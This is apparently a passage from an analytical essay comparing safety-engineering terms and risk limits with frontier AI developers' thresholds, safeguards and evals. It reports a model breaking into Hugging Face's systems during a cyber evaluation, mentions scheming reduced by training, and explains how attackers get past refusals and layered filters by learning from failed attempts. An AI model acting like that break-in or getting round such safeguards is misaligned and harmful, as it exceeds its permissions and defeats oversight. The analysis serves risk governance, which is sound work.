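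Anthropic had published a similar draft in July 2026, with a scale from 0 to 4, and its examples show the effect over time. In one, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak gets a higher score at that time because the draft assumes that no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the score is zero. Anthropic notes that the model behaves the same way in both cases and that only the baseline has changed.

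Both scales are therefore meant to measure, roughly, the harm that attackers could do with the jailbreak minus the harm they could do without it. Engineers don't usually subtract a baseline like this. When they assess a syringe pump, for example, they don't deduct the overdoses that patients would have suffered with a competitor's pump.

The subtraction can produce odd results when several models are equally dangerous. Suppose attackers do $100 million of damage a year to an industry, and a jailbreak of one company's model raises this to $300 million. Then someone finds an equally useful jailbreak of a second company's model. Damage stays at $300 million because attackers already had the first jailbreak, so the second scores zero. But the first now scores zero too, because fixing it alone would not reduce the damage. Each company can truthfully score its own jailbreak at zero while the industry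 loses an extra $200 million a year.

California's SB 53 uses a baseline that avoids this. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if that information comes from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model. A developer therefore can't discount a risk because a competitor's model provides similar information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

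The difference is the right thing to measure when deciding what to repair first, because a team with time to fix one jailbreak this week should fix the one that would help attackers most. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum also stresses that a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, and that companies should still deal with it through their ordinary procedures. The score is misleading when someone quotes it as a measure of how dangerous a model is.

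Microsoft, a founding member of the Forum, uses "severity" in a sense much closer to the engineers'. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft thinks people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone. The two uses are compatible because Microsoft applies the word to incidents and the Forum applies it to techniques that someone might use. A security manager who receives both kinds of severity score could easily compare them by mistake.

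### Without either word

By Chalmers's test, the disagreements over translation are verbal, because little is left to argue about once nobody may say "hazard", "particular risk" or "hazardous event". McDermid et al. and Feakins et al. could all accept that a model can guide a novice, that this harms nobody until someone asks, and that filters sometimes fail. Similarly, an engineer and a member of the Forum could agree that a certain jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can do, and that attackers can already do a great deal.

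People still disagree about how to value the worst outcomes. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model might cause an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is still infinite, so every such model would be equally unacceptable. They propose the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may stop when the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But infinite severity makes this calculation unusable too, because even the tiniest reduction in probability would justify any expense, so someone has to choose a finite number. If that number is the roughly 8 billion people now alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths. People who also count future generations would choose a far larger number.

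The main remaining disagreement is whether anyone can estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe well enough to act on it. Khlaaf doubts it. But Clymer and colleagues sketched a limit of 0.1% per deployment, and Buhl and colleagues sketched one of one in ten million per year. Those limits are usable only if someone can make such estimates.

Experience alone is not enough to make the estimate. After *n* independent trials without a catastrophe, a developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only probabilities above about 3/*n*. Supporting the 0.1% limit this way would take about 3,000 similar deployments without a catastrophe, and supporting a limit of one in ten million per year would take 30 million years of operation without one. Aircraft engineers also have too little operating data to estimate the probability of their rarest failures, so they rely on detailed knowledge of the design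 as well, but nobody has that kind of knowledge of a learned model.

Expert judgment is the obvious substitute, and people could test whether it is good enough by giving two teams the same evidence about the pathogen and asking each for the probability of an outbreak within a year. A government could use answers that differed by a factor of ten to tell a model that comfortably meets a limit from one that far exceeds it. But if the answers differed by a factor of 10,000, whether the company could release its model would depend on which team the government had asked.

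## What a "threshold" limits

A safety engineer's threshold usually marks a level of risk above which an activity has to change or stop. Frontier developers set most of their thresholds on what a model can do, because they can test that, while their estimates of risk could be wrong by a factor of 10,000. A model that exceeds a capability threshold can stay in use if its developer adds safeguards. Anyone who confuses the two kinds of threshold may accuse a company of breaking a risk limit it never set. They may also assume that a model below the threshold carries an acceptable risk, when nobody has decided what risk is acceptable.

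### Britain's limits on the risk of death

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, has published figures for how much risk is tolerable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, divides risks into three regions. People should not run an *unacceptable* risk whatever its benefits, unless they can change the activity to reduce the risk or have exceptional reasons to continue. They may run a *tolerable* risk for the sake of its benefits if they keep it as low as reasonably practicable. A *broadly acceptable* risk is one that most people would consider trivial, and HSE doesn't usually ask for more to be done about it. The boundaries between the regions are yearly probabilities:

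| What HSE limits | Guideline |
|---|---|
| A worker's risk of death | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 |
| The risk of death that an activity imposes on a member of the public "in the wider interest of society" | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 |
| Anyone's risk of death | Broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| The chance that an accident at one major industrial site kills 50 or more people | Unacceptable above 1 in 5,000 |

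HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of what the limit for workers allows. HSE also sometimes acts on risks that are already low. Domestic gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s, which is within the broadly acceptable region, but HSE still took firm action against landlords who saved money by skipping cheap safety checks. It describes the figures as guidelines that people should apply with common sense.

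Politicians as well as engineers helped set these numbers. HSE first published an account of tolerable risk in 1988, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The limit for accidents that kill 50 people comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where homes stood close to several industrial installations. Parliament discussed the risk estimates, and ministers decided that the risk after improvements was only just tolerable.

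Most practical decisions concern risks below the upper limits, which must still be made "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The leading case is *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The court held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. If a guard rail costs £2 million and prevents injuries valued at £1 million, the owner can't refuse it merely because it costs more than it saves. The owner could almost certainly refuse it if it cost £500 million. HSE has no formula for the cases in between, but it expects owners to accept a larger disproportion when the risk is greater.

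Under HSE's guidance to its inspectors, a company can't justify skipping a precaution by saying it can't afford it, and it can't assume a practice is good enough just because the whole industry follows it.

Some engineers are unhappy with how industry uses the figures. Stanley and three fellow consultants called their paper on the subject *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

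### What happens at a capability threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. They concern "severe harm", defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches the High level if it would significantly increase an existing danger, and the Critical level if it could create an unprecedented kind of danger. For cyberattacks, a model is High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

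OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards have to achieve.

Deciding whether a model has reached a level is partly a matter of judgment. Automated tests have preset scores that suggest a model may have reached the level. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's leaders, then considers all the evidence and can ask for slower studies by experts. If the group concludes that the model is below High, the framework may require nothing more, although OpenAI has other safety measures for lesser harms. An engineer working under ALARP would have to keep looking for reasonable precautions.

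Google DeepMind's critical capability levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels also link abilities to safeguards. OpenAI gives a practical reason for this approach. It tracks a capability only if evals can measure it and it corresponds closely to the potential for severe harm, whereas no test can measure the yearly probability of a catastrophe.

Safety regulators sometimes set limits that, like capability thresholds, use something measurable in place of the risk. HSE, for example, limits how much of a hazardous substance workers may breathe in. It acknowledges that for most substances nobody has the data to convert exposure into a probability of illness, so it bases each substance's limit on toxicology or on what good practice can achieve. But an employer who exceeds a *maximum exposure limit* has to bring the exposure back down, whereas a developer whose model exceeds a capability threshold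 can leave the model's ability unchanged and put safeguards around it.

### Deriving a capability limit from a risk limit

A simple model connects the two kinds of threshold. Suppose *N* people can use an AI model and a share *a* of them try to cause a catastrophe with it in a given year. Safeguards block a share *m* of those people. For the rest, the model raises the probability of success by Δ*p*, and each success kills *h* people. The number of deaths a year that the model can be expected to add is then

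*N* × *a* × Δ*p* × (1 − *m*) × *h*

If society tolerates at most *T* such deaths a year, the greatest tolerable value of Δ*p* is

Δ*p*\* = *T* / (*N* × *a* × (1 − *m*) × *h*)

Here Δ*p*\* is a capability threshold in the strict sense, because it limits how much help the model may give an attacker. In an invented example, 100 million people have access to the model, 1 in 10 million of them attempts an attack each year, safeguards block 90% of the attempts, and each successful attack kills 1,000 people. Ten people try each year, and one gets past the safeguards. If society tolerates one death a year, the model may raise that person's chance of success by no more than 0.001.

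The limit moves when the circumstances change, even if the model stays the same:

| Change to the invented example | Greatest tolerable Δ*p* |
|---|---|
| None | 0.001 |
| The number of users doubles | 0.0005 |
| Safeguards block 99% of attempts | 0.01 |
| A thief publishes the model's weights, so safeguards block nothing | 0.0001 |
| Only 1,000 people have access | No limit (the formula gives 100, and a probability can't exceed 1) |

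A company that doubles its users and keeps the same capability threshold has doubled the risk it accepts, perhaps without noticing. The last row shows why a developer might let a few people use a model that it would not give to everyone. That row assumes that those people are no more likely than anyone else to attempt an attack and that nobody steals the model.

If *T* is one expected death a year and each attack kills 1,000 people, the threshold allows one attack every 1,000 years on average. In a country of 60 million people, each person's yearly risk is then 1 in 60 million, far below the level HSE considers broadly acceptable. But HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people is one in 5,000 years. Meeting that limit would require a *T* one-fifth as large, which lowers Δ*p*\* to 0.0002. HSE meant the limit for single industrial sites, and nobody has decided whether it should also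 apply to an AI model with users everywhere.

The formula also treats its terms as independent, which they are not. More people may try if a model is more capable, and if doubling Δ*p* also doubled *a*, expected deaths would quadruple. The people who get past the safeguards are probably more skilled than those who give up. An average value for *h* doesn't distinguish an attack that always kills 1,000 people from one that usually fails but might kill a million. The formula also leaves out the lives a model could save, for example by helping a hospital find flaws in its network before an attacker does.

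A more serious omission is harm that no user intends. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation. With no malicious users, *N* × *a* is zero and the formula predicts no harm. A developer would need a separate term for what a model does on its own, and there is even less evidence for estimating that term.

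Even for deliberate misuse, the number of people who would attempt an attack is mostly guesswork. If the true share were between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million, Δ*p*\* in the example could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.01. The developer would still have to work out which eval score corresponds to a given Δ*p*.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, who study AI governance, accept this difficulty in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They consider risk thresholds better grounded in principle than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies state how much risk would be too much, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. The recommendation seems sound even when the estimates are poor, because publishing values for *N*, *a* and *T* lets critics dispute specific figures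 instead of having to guess, from only a description of a dangerous ability, how much harm the company was prepared to accept.

### GPT-6 Astra above the Critical threshold

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply its highest level for the first time. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a model called Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. That pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra.

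On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra, "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

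Some readers had taken Critical to mean that OpenAI would stop. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, explained the level in the earlier version as "do not train further", and suggested going back to an earlier copy of the model or even deleting it. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) used the word "unsafe" to explain the level. Anyone who understood it that way would conclude that OpenAI had released a model over the limit.

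Chalmers's test resolves part of this disagreement by banning the words "threshold" and "critical". Both sides can then agree that Astra can break into well-protected systems, that OpenAI had promised to add safeguards to any such model, and that it added some before the release. They could still disagree about whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development, because it paused some work and continued other work under stricter controls. The answer depends on when OpenAI had settled what the safeguards must achieve, and on whether the promise already applied on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level but had not confirmed it. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it was still describing the revision as future work.

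HSE's rule for unacceptable risks also allows an activity to continue after changes, so the engineers' limit is less absolute than it sounds. The two kinds of threshold differ in what someone has to check after the changes. At Canvey Island, the improvements reduced the risk, and ministers then judged the reduced risk. Astra's safeguards left its underlying ability above the Critical level, so checking the capability threshold again could not show whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI had to assess the remaining risk to find that out.

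Its framework does require such an assessment, but the standard is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it gives no figure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique written when the 2025 version appeared, called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse. OpenAI did publish results from its tests of attempts to get round Astra's safeguards. The model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. If real attackers fared the same way, the expected harm would stay the same even if the model were nearly five times as helpful to those who got through. That is a considerable improvement, but without a value for *T* it can't show that the remaining harm is tolerable.

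### Capability levels and safety integrity levels

Feakins and colleagues suggest that the engineering counterpart of the frontier levels may be the *safety integrity level* (SIL), which states how reliably a protective system must work. Engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without the protection and divide that by how often they can tolerate it. Suppose a chemical tank would overflow dangerously once in 10 years, and the tolerable rate is once in 20,000 years. The automatic shut-off must then reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000, so it can fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed.

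Khlaaf and Myers West list the four levels in a table. SIL 1 covers risk reductions by a factor of 10 to 100, and each further level raises that range tenfold, up to 100,000 at the top of SIL 4. The shut-off on the tank would need SIL 3. Strictly, a SIL is a requirement that engineers derive from a risk threshold and place on the protection, although Khlaaf and Myers West present the levels as an example of risk thresholds.

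A SIL is more like the safeguards that a capability level requires than the level itself, because a SIL grades protection and a capability level grades danger. A shut-off at SIL 4 is more trustworthy than one at SIL 1, but a model at Critical is more dangerous than one at High. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that meet a "High standard" when a model reaches the High level, and this standard has a role similar to that of a SIL.

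The standard doesn't set *T*, the limit used in the earlier formula. Safeguards that block a share *m* of attempts reduce the risk by a factor of 1/(1 − *m*), so blocking 90% gives a factor of 10, at the bottom of SIL 1. Suppose the model in the invented example raised an attacker's chance of success by 0.02. Without safeguards, it would add 200 expected deaths a year. To meet a limit of one death a year, the safeguards would have to reduce the risk by a factor of 200, which falls in SIL 2, by blocking 99.5% of attempts. A developer that hasn't chosen *T* can't do this calculation. It can tell that one set of safeguards is stronger than another, but not which one is sufficient for the model.

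The analogy is weaker still because attackers can rephrase a refused request and try again. Astra's refusal rate would correspond to a reduction by a factor of about 12, but calling this SIL 1 would be a mistake, because the requests were deliberate attempts to defeat the model and refusal is only one of several layers of protection.

Feakins and colleagues mention that engineers have long had reservations about SILs. But they think equivalent standards for frontier AI would help, because SILs are usually based on industry standards, whereas each AI developer defines its own levels under voluntary commitments. This is a good reason to borrow the idea, since a shared standard would let outsiders compare two companies' safeguards, even if its writers had to start with rough estimates.

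### Who may set the limit

Khlaaf and Myers West think the developers shouldn't decide how much risk is acceptable. They distinguish *risk tolerance*, the amount of risk a society will put up with, from a *risk threshold*, the measured level above which somebody must act. In their view, the threshold should follow from the tolerance, and a society can discover its tolerance only through public deliberation. They want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on limits for AI, including how many deaths people would accept and whom the limits should protect.

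Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer whose view of the technologist's role they adopt, also warned against leaving the decision to a calculation. He thought people in a democracy care about how harm is distributed as well as how much there is. For example, they may think it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each. The formula in this section adds up deaths and can't account for such preferences. Starr himself proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 1 death a year per 10,000 people, the same as HSE's later limit for the public. His example suggests that engineers can recommend a limit as long as somebody else has the authority to reject it.

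Engineering practice is more complicated than Khlaaf and Myers West imply. The 61508 Association's *Legacy Systems Basic Principles for Safety* (2009), written for companies with older industrial control systems, makes management responsible for defining the organisation's tolerable risk. Feakins and colleagues describe a "risk owner" inside the organisation who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. So a company that sets its own figure is acting within the engineering tradition. But a British factory owner who does this has a legal duty to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable. HSE can reject the owner's judgment, and a court makes the final decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

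OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. An owner could make a similar argument under ALARP, because a filter prevents little harm if attackers can use another company's model. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the argument holds, whereas the owner would have to persuade an inspector and perhaps a judge.

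The law has started to apply to these decisions. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier developers (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. SB 53 sets no maximum probability for a catastrophe, so *T* is still unspecified.

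The developers' best defence is that a public limit could take too long to set. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge that a society can take years or decades to agree on acceptable risks. OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High for cyberattacks in February 2026 and placed Astra at Critical less than seven months later. Unless a developer stopped work to wait for a public limit, it needed some rule in the meantime. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung want companies to set risk thresholds for now, but agree that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to define them. The two sides therefore disagree more about what a company may do before a public limit exists than about who should eventually set that limit.

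At Canvey Island, ministers judged the risk from one group of installations without waiting for a general theory of tolerable risk, and HSE later made that judgment into a guideline for others. A government could start more quickly by doing the same with a single model and saying whether the risk from its release is tolerable. It would need an estimate of that risk, as ministers had for Canvey Island. When OpenAI explained on 1 September why Astra was ready for release, it reported refusal rates and security test results but did not estimate how much harm to expect in a year.

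## What "mitigation" does

Frontier developers call almost any safeguard on a model a mitigation, including filters, trained refusals and the security around the weights. Safety engineers often reserve the word for measures that limit the damage after something has gone wrong, and they would rather prevent the failure. This difference in usage is fairly easy to clear up, but it is harder to say how much anyone can rely on protection that a developer adds to a finished model, and whether several layers are much better than one.

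### Eliminating a hazard before guarding against it

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard that military suppliers know as MIL-STD-882E, lists five ways to deal with a hazard, from most to least effective. Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation, cuts each of them to a line. For the syringe pump they might look like this:

1. **Eliminate the hazard through the choice of design.** The hospital switches to a painkiller that can't stop a patient's breathing.
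2. **Alter the design to reduce the risk.** The manufacturer fits a smaller syringe, so a runaway pump delivers less of the drug.
3. **Add engineered features or devices.** A mechanical limiter holds the pump below a certain rate.
4. **Add warning devices.** An alarm calls a nurse.
5. **Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.** Staff learn to check the rate twice.

Engineers move down the list only when the options above are not feasible or don't reduce the risk enough. If a hazard could kill or permanently disable someone, the Department of Defense advises against relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone. It also has a separate probability level, "Eliminated", for hazards that are no longer present. Warnings and training can't move a hazard to that level, however rare accidents become.

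### Before and after the hazardous event

Many engineers separate prevention from mitigation with a bow-tie diagram, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram* describes for people who manage military equipment. The hazardous event, or "top event", is the knot in the middle. Lines connect it to its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. Safeguards are drawn as bars across these lines. Those on the left eliminate a cause or prevent the event, and those on the right mitigate the consequences or help people recover. The Ministry of Defence expects equivalent safeguards on both sides.

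Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) explains the right-hand side with the example of a car on a busy motorway, where the top event is the driver losing control. In the CAA's *Recovery controls*, anti-lock brakes keep the loss of control from affecting other motorists, and an airbag makes a fatal injury less likely. The CAA uses "mitigating" only for the airbag, because it acts on the severity of the outcome.

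Some engineers use the word more broadly. The Department of Defense defines a mitigation measure as any action needed to eliminate a hazard or, failing that, to reduce its risk. Switching to a harmless painkiller is a mitigation under this definition, but not on a bow-tie. Frontier developers therefore didn't invent the broad sense, and an engineer who says they misuse the word would have to say the same of the Department of Defense.

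Suppose the top event in a bow-tie diagram of the pathogen scenario is a model giving a novice working instructions. Removing dangerous training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and limiting access go on the left, as prevention. On the right, as mitigation, the company closes the account and alerts the police, a DNA supplier turns down an order, and hospitals treat the sick. Nearly everything developers call mitigation is prevention on this diagram, and other people are responsible for most of what the diagram counts as mitigation. If the analyst makes the outbreak the top event instead, closing the account moves to the left and becomes prevention too.

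Without the word "mitigation", an engineer and a developer could agree that a filter acts before the instructions reach anyone and a vaccine acts afterwards. They might still disagree about whether the company should do more to prepare for what happens afterwards. Bloomfield and Rushby think AI developers concentrate too much on keeping a system in its normal state. Engineers also plan for what happens when it develops an error, how it can fail with the least loss, and how people recover if it does cause harm. Recovery isn't always possible, and Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of leaked secrets. A model's weights fit this example, because a company can't recall every copy once someone has published them.

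### Five safeguards on the engineers' scale

The developers' main safeguards fit the order of preference only roughly:

| Safeguard | Nearest engineering equivalent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous training data | Elimination if the ability disappears, a design alteration if it only weakens | The model may work out the missing knowledge or look it up |
| Refusal training | A design alteration by definition, a guard in practice | The ability is still there, and some users get past the refusal |
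| Input filters | An engineered device | The filter doesn't recognise every dangerous request |
| Access limits | A device if software enforces them, a procedure if they depend on users' honesty | An approved user may have bad intentions |
| Protection of the weights | A lock that keeps other guards in place | A single theft can remove most of the other safeguards |

Refusal training is the hardest to place. It makes more sense to rank it by how it fails, which puts it alongside the filters. A developer could rank it at the top of the scale, because ISO/IEC define inherently safe design as eliminating hazards or reducing risks by changing a product's "design or operating characteristics", and training a model to refuse does change how it operates. But ISO/IEC put inherent measures first because they are likely to remain effective, and people regularly defeat refusals.

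Engineers can also confuse the two sides of the bow-tie when they discuss AI. Feakins and colleagues give limits on who can use a model, and guardrails against harmful behaviour, as examples of reducing the *severity* of consequences. Both mainly reduce the likelihood that someone gets dangerous help; checking customers' identities, for example, would not make an outbreak less severe.

A more important difference is the order in which developers use these measures. In the Google DeepMind framework that McDermid and colleagues examined, safety training and filters came first, and preventing access to the capability altogether came last, at the highest level of danger. An engineer would first ask whether elimination was possible and turn to filters if it was not. Google DeepMind's order had a practical basis, since nobody knew how to remove a capability reliably, and removing knowledge of biology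 may also make a model less useful to doctors. But a developer that reaches the top level has already trained the model, so it has missed the easiest opportunity to leave something out.

### Scores before and after mitigation

Developers often test a model twice, once without safeguards and once with them, and report the results as "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation". For example, a model might complete 80 of 100 tasks that an attacker would need, but only five with its safeguards on. The first score shows what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards, and the second shows what an ordinary user would get.

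The Department of Defense has a similar pair of terms. "Initial risk" is the first assessment of a hazard and stays fixed as a baseline, while "target risk" is the level the programme manager plans to reach with mitigation measures. Both combine the severity of an accident with its probability. The developers' scores measure what a model does in a test, so the fall from 80 to five does not mean that risk has fallen by a factor of 16.

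The same post-mitigation score can also describe very different models. One may have lost the ability, another may have it but refuse to use it, and a third may answer but have its answers blocked by a separate filter. A thief who copies the weights does not get the filter and can try to train the refusals away. Only the model that has lost the ability would still score close to five.

Removing training data makes "pre-mitigation" ambiguous. A developer can switch off a filter to see what difference it makes, much as an engineer can test a pump with its limiter disconnected. But if the developer left dangerous biology out of the training data, there is no model trained with that data to compare against unless the company pays to train one. The pre-mitigation score then includes the effect of a mitigation, perhaps the most effective one, and a comparison of scores before and after mitigation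 gives the developer no credit for it.

According to Feakins and colleagues, Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer could base a safety case on just one of the two scores and then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues think this misreads British military practice, where testing continues after release, but suggest AI researchers' own narrow safety cases may have caused the misunderstanding.

### Protection added to a finished model

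Bloomfield and Rushby liken adjusting an AI model to make it safe to a fox guarding the henhouse, because developers don't trust the original model and nobody understands the adjusted one in detail either. When engineers can't establish that a component is trustworthy, they normally add a separate one to compensate. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a *guard*, a simpler program that engineers can examine thoroughly and that checks the main component's behaviour as it runs. They found no mention of such designs in the company and national frameworks they looked at.

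This was too harsh as a description of the whole industry, because Google DeepMind's framework already included filters, which are separate from the model. But a filter on a chatbot is rarely the kind of guard they mean. A guard works well when checking a result is easier than producing it. For example, a guard can protect a nuclear reactor by measuring a few temperatures, pressures and flows, without a detailed model of the core. Nobody has found a similarly simple measurement that identifies dangerous text. Recognising a harmful answer in biology may require a good deal of biological knowledge, so developers tend to use another learned model as the filter, and that model is about as hard to examine as the one it guards.

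Dobbe objects to taking a model as given and adding software to it. He thinks commercial pressure leads companies to add another patch when they ought to redesign the system. In his view, people who speak of "mitigation" have already accepted that some of the risk will remain, and he considers it impossible to rule out unsafe outputs from models this flexible and opaque. That leaves the people responsible with two options. They can design the surrounding system so that an unsafe output does no harm, as a hospital might by having a pharmacist check every dose the model suggests, or they can gather evidence that the outputs are too dangerous and reconsider whether to use the model.

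The pharmacist is a good safeguard against a model's mistakes, but not against a person who wants the dangerous output, because nobody checks the output after that person receives it. The developer's own safeguards are therefore often the last ones before deliberate misuse causes harm, apart from measures such as checks on DNA orders.

Developers have evidence that adjusting a model works. OpenAI and Apollo Research cut scheming more than tenfold with *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it acts. Developers can also act before a model is finished. Feakins and colleagues list changing the training data among the steps that could limit a model's knowledge of weapons, if not remove it entirely.

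The scheming result is evidence against the idea that a model can't help guard against its own misbehavior, because the adjusted model behaved much better in the tests. It does less to answer Bloomfield and Rushby's argument that tests of a system nobody understands give little assurance about situations the testers didn't try. Engineers have more reason to trust data removal than refusal training, because it keeps information out of the model instead of relying on the model to refuse. It would also give some protection if the model were stolen, because the thief would have to find the missing material and train the model on it. The protection is weaker if the model can find that material by searching the web.

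### When two filters miss the same attempt

Developers' best argument for relying on imperfect safeguards is that they use several. Suppose one filter checks what users ask and another checks what the model answers, and each misses 1 in 100 dangerous attempts. The share that gets past both is

(share the first filter misses) × (share of those that the second also misses)

If the filters fail independently, the second misses 1 in 100 of the attempts that got past the first, just as it would with any others. Together they miss 1 in 10,000. If they are perfectly correlated, the second misses everything the first missed, and the pair still misses 1 in 100. Most real pairs are probably somewhere between these extremes:

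| Share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses | Attempts that get past both, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 100% (perfectly correlated) | 100 |

If the second filter misses 10% of what the first misses, a developer that assumes the two fail independently will underestimate how often both fail by a factor of ten. Testing each filter separately would not reveal the mistake, because each still misses 1 in 100.

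McDermid and colleagues expect overlap in AI systems. They worry about an AI adviser trained on the same data as the system it judges. The same problem applies to filters, and it may be worse if a company builds its filter by adapting the model that the filter is supposed to check. Theft of the weights would be a common cause of failure, like a flood that disables several protections at once, because it would remove the input filter, the output filter and the access limits together.

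Engineers try to reduce the overlap by having separate teams develop the backup in a different way. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that this makes a system more reliable, but they say it is very hard to work out how much, and that nobody can simply assume the failures are independent. Adding a different filter therefore probably improves safety a good deal, but adds much less confidence in any particular reliability figure. Engineers in the process industries count a measure as a barrier on a bow-tie diagram only if it is effective, independent and auditable.

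Even independent filters give less protection against an attacker who can learn from failed attempts. Someone who guesses blindly would need about 10,000 attempts, on average, to get past both filters. If he can tell which filter stopped him and can reuse whatever worked against the first, he needs about 100 attempts for each, or 200 in all. A developer can make this harder by not revealing which filter blocked a request and by closing accounts that make repeated attempts.

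A developer can avoid assuming that layers fail independently by testing them all together and counting the attempts that get through. But to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts succeed, the developer would need about 30,000 attempts, all of them failing, and they would have to resemble what real attackers do. Until someone has run that test, we can reasonably believe that two filters are better than one, but multiplying their failure rates isn't justified.

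### The risk that remains

In engineering, somebody has to accept the residual risk that these measures leave. Gill shows how the US military changed this step in 2012. The previous edition of its standard called for the "appropriate authority" to review and accept the risk. The Department of Defense now requires acceptance before people face any known hazard of the system, including during tests, and again if experience shows that the risk is higher or lower than expected. A frontier developer that followed this rule would reconsider its decision to accept the risk whenever users found a new way past the safeguards or the company connected the model to new tools.

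Feakins and colleagues illustrate residual risk with a model that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The ability comes from the training data, and the developer can't remove it completely, so the developer trains the model on people's ratings of its answers. Because this training is imperfect, the developer then adds deliberative alignment to reduce the remaining risk. The rating-based training may also make the model more likely to flatter users, and a "risk owner" in the company may accept that side effect.

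The example follows the engineers' order of preference, but both of its protective layers are further training of the same model. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise this arrangement, and McDermid and colleagues would check it for a common cause of failure. The example also includes no estimate of the weapons risk remaining after both rounds of training. The risk owner would need that estimate far more than they would need to know whether the model has started to flatter people.

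## What "evaluation" and "assurance" can justify

Whoever accepts the risk that remains despite a model's safeguards needs to know how large it is. At a frontier developer, most of the evidence comes from evals. Decision-makers who hear that a model "passed its evaluation", or that an outside firm has provided "assurance", may assume that someone has judged the risk acceptable, when often nobody has. Even a large set of good test results supports a narrower claim than people tend to draw from it.

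### Three activities called evaluation

In frontier AI safety, "evaluation" usually means an eval, a test run on a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for how outsiders should examine AI companies, uses the word more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Interviewing a company's staff could therefore count as evaluation.

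In ISO/IEC Guide 51, *risk evaluation* means deciding whether a risk that engineers have already analysed exceeds the tolerable level. ISO 31000 uses the phrase in much the same way, for comparing the results of an analysis with criteria that the organisation has already set. Running a syringe pump for 1,000 hours and counting the wrong doses is a test, whereas an evaluation needs a criterion for deciding whether hospitals should accept a risk such as one injury in a million infusions.

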